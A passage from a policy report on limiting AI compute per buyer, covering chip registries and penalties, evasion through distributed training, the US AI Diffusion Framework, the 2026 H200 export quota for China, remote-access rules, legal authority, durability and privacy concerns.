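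Auditors can then compare the registry with factory sales and electricity bills. A site that draws 140 megawatts has enough power for about 100,000 H100s. If its owner has registered only 60,000, an inspector should visit.

Limits are harder to enforce when AI projects can move abroad. Heim and colleagues think oversight through cloud companies will work only if many countries adopt it, because projects will otherwise move to places with weaker rules. The United States has unusual reach because its export controls apply to American chip technology around the world, but they don't give it the same control over chips that China designs and makes itself.

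Penalties must also be large enough to deter cheating. If permits cost $2 per GPU-hour, a lab that secretly runs 100,000 extra chips for a year saves about $1.75 billion. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, it would still gain on average unless the fine exceeded $7 billion. California's law on frontier AI developers, by comparison, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million. A regulator could also deduct several times the excess from the lab's next quota, so that the lab would lose compute as well as money.

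### Training spread over many small sites

Inspectors can find a frontier data centre from its power use or from satellite images. In distributed training, many smaller sites each train a copy of the same model and exchange updates only occasionally, so they can be far apart and use ordinary internet connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer that tries to avoid regulation this way.

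The simulated developer faces the strictest registration rule yet proposed, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman works. The rule covers any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training compute using only sites too small to require registration. Exceeding the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Exceeding California's threshold of 10^26 would take several billion dollars' worth, because coordinating so many sites wastes much of their computing power.

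These costs are extrapolations, because the largest published training run of this kind used about 5×10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. The simulation assumes that the developer has enough good training data and can work for up to two years without being discovered.

Rahman doubts that governments could stop distributed training by slowing internet connections or monitoring traffic, since developers can disguise their traffic and slower connections would hurt everyone. Other measures look more promising:

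| Measure | Against private companies | Against governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |

A developer with hundreds of sites needs many people to install and maintain them, and any of those workers could report the developer. Rahman suggests rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Financial auditors could look for unexplained purchases. The United States and Russia set a precedent for inspections by visiting each other's nuclear sites from 2011 to 2022.

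Distributed training threatens rules about training runs or data centres more than it threatens a per-buyer limit. It hides where the chips are, but the developer still has to obtain them, and needs more than it would at a single site. A registry that traces most chips to their ultimate owners would therefore reveal a large violation even if inspectors never found the sites.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

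American quotas on chips for other countries are the closest governments have come to limiting buyers of compute. The most elaborate were in the AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS issued a week before President Biden left office. It measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

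The framework set no cap for the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and kept a near-ban on sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Everywhere else, BIS would license up to 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) per country for 2025 to 2027. A country that gave the United States certain assurances could get up to twice as much.

Large companies from the United States and its partners could apply for a general approval to build data centres abroad. It came with three limits on where they could put their own AI compute:

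- no more than 25% outside the partner countries
- no more than 7% in any single country outside that group
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

A company with 2 million H100s could therefore put up to 140,000 in India, while one with 200,000 could put only 14,000 there. The percentages let the largest companies expand the most. They limited where a company could put its chips but did not stop it from buying most of the world's supply.

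Companies could instead seek approval for one country at a time. Each approved company then had its own allowance in that country, which rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.06 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that these chips did not count towards the country's cap. A country with just one such company could therefore have had about 370,000 H100s by 2027, more than seven times its nominal cap.

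The Trump administration announced the framework's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the framework would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS told its officials not to enforce the framework but left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. Because the limits were never enforced, the framework provides no evidence of how well country caps or company percentages would have worked.

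### The H200 quota for China

A quota on sales of Nvidia's H200 to China took effect in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. For each product, the computing power an exporter sends to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of what it has shipped to US customers for domestic use since the product went on sale.

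If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The limit rises with American sales, so it would stop rising once American customers stopped buying the ageing chip. Exporters must also show that the sales won't delay American orders, list any Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely, and have an independent American laboratory test each shipment.

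The published rule has no per-buyer limit, but the licences apparently do. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, citing Reuters, reported that ten companies could each buy up to 75,000 chips. By August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the limit at 100,000 each, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

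Few of the chips reached their buyers at first. Nvidia received its first small licence in February, but Chinese companies held back from buying after guidance from their government, which wants them to use domestic chips. In July, an American official told Congress that very few H200s had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August.

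Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, but Nvidia did not explain why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, and that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

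Beijing's restrictions therefore seem to have limited China's supply more than the American ceiling did. The chips in Hong Kong also show a weakness of counting shipments. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips would count against the quota even though no one is using them.

### What is in force in December 2026

The November rule on remote access formally rescinded the Diffusion Framework. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, to or for a company from a restricted country. Data centres that share work or data digitally count as one. The requirement doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

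The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that report their shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Measure | Limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Framework: country caps | 790 million TPP for 2025–27 | Never enforced; rescinded |
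| Diffusion Framework: company limits | 25%, 7% and 50% of a company's own compute | Never enforced; rescinded |
| H200 sales to China and Macau | 50% of American shipments of the same chip | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Remote access for restricted companies | Licence needed above 12 million TPP | In force; existing operators have 90 days to get a licence |

The 12 million TPP is a threshold for review, not a cap, since BIS can still approve larger amounts case by case.

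### Who could impose a domestic limit

Export law gives BIS authority over chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, but not over how many chips OpenAI may use in Texas.

Even its authority over renting abroad is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise cloud companies that its export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the companies weren't sending the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. A court might decide that the November rule goes beyond what Congress has allowed.

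For domestic buyers, the closest existing power is probably the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce materials to national defence and forbid people to hoard them. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to order developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Using the act to permanently limit each company's share of compute would be much harder to defend in court.

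Competition authorities can block a merger or act against a company that abuses its position, but they work case by case. A standing limit with auctions would need a law from Congress, like the one that authorised spectrum auctions in 1993. The FAA's attempt to auction airport slots shows the risk of going ahead without such a law.

The law would also have to say how the government may raise money. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which complicates any sale of export quotas. The government collects its 25% of H200 sales to China as a tariff, by having the chips pass through the United States first.

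Enforcing a limit is much easier at a shared facility because the operator can write it into every user's contract. A group of governments could agree on a common limit, but each would probably need its own law to enforce it.

### Whether a limit would last

US chip export policy changed direction several times in under two years. The Diffusion Framework lasted four months, the January 2026 rule loosened sales to China after months of lobbying by Nvidia, and the November rule tightened controls again. BIS can issue export rules without advance notice or public comment, so a new administration can replace them almost as quickly as they were issued.

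A law from Congress would last longer, partly because laws are hard to repeal. Companies that had paid for permits would also have a reason to defend the scheme, since their permits would be worthless without it. But they would defend the parts that suited them, and large companies would have the most money to spend on lobbying.

Large buyers could weaken a limit without openly opposing it. They might ask for a narrow definition of affiliates, a long exemption for existing leases or a limit just above their current share. They might also support expensive security rules that smaller competitors can't afford. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it adds $20 per chip for a company with a million chips, but $4,000 per chip for one with 5,000. The Diffusion Framework's conditions for approved data centres included annual security certification and either round-the-clock patrols or an intruder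 detection system.

Using cloud companies as inspectors creates another conflict of interest. Google would have to check whether Anthropic, a customer and competitor, had exceeded its limit, and perhaps cut it off. A safer system would have cloud companies report only totals, the regulator decide on penalties, and independent auditors check the cloud companies' own AI labs. Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape the rules by calling its compute use internal.

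Legislators could protect the limit by writing the percentage and the affiliate test into the law and requiring every exemption to be published with an end date. This would make it harder for the regulator to correct mistakes, but also harder for it to weaken the limit.

### Privacy and surveillance

Krier fears that monitoring compute would give governments the tools for repression, and this concern also applies to limits on buyers. A government that knows who uses large amounts of compute could harass a company it dislikes or pass a developer's plans to a favoured rival. Foreign customers may also avoid American cloud providers if their records go to the US government.

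The main reply is that a per-buyer limit needs very little information. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies already have enough data to tell how much compute a customer has used and whether it was for training or running models, without reading the customer's code or conversations. A limit on quantity doesn't require checking what data went into a model, which would take much more access. Cloud companies could also send a warning only when a customer's total reached a set fraction of the limit, an idea Ansari attributes to Egan and Heim.

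The scheme's intrusiveness depends mostly on the size of the smallest users it covers. At September 2026 rents, 1,000 H100s cost about $2.4 million a month, so a reporting threshold of 1,000 H100s would exempt individuals and most small firms. Sixteen H100s cost about $38,000 a month, so the threshold in Rahman's study would cover many university laboratories and start-ups but exempt ordinary research workstations.

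A per-buyer limit can work with the higher threshold, even though fear of distributed training pushes regulators towards the lower one. If the scheme covers 16 million chips, a company hiding 1% of them at sites with fewer than 1,000 chips each needs more than 160 secret sites. It also has to buy 160,000 chips without the purchases appearing in the manufacturers' sales records. A law could set the threshold at 1,000 chips and require a legislative vote to lower it.
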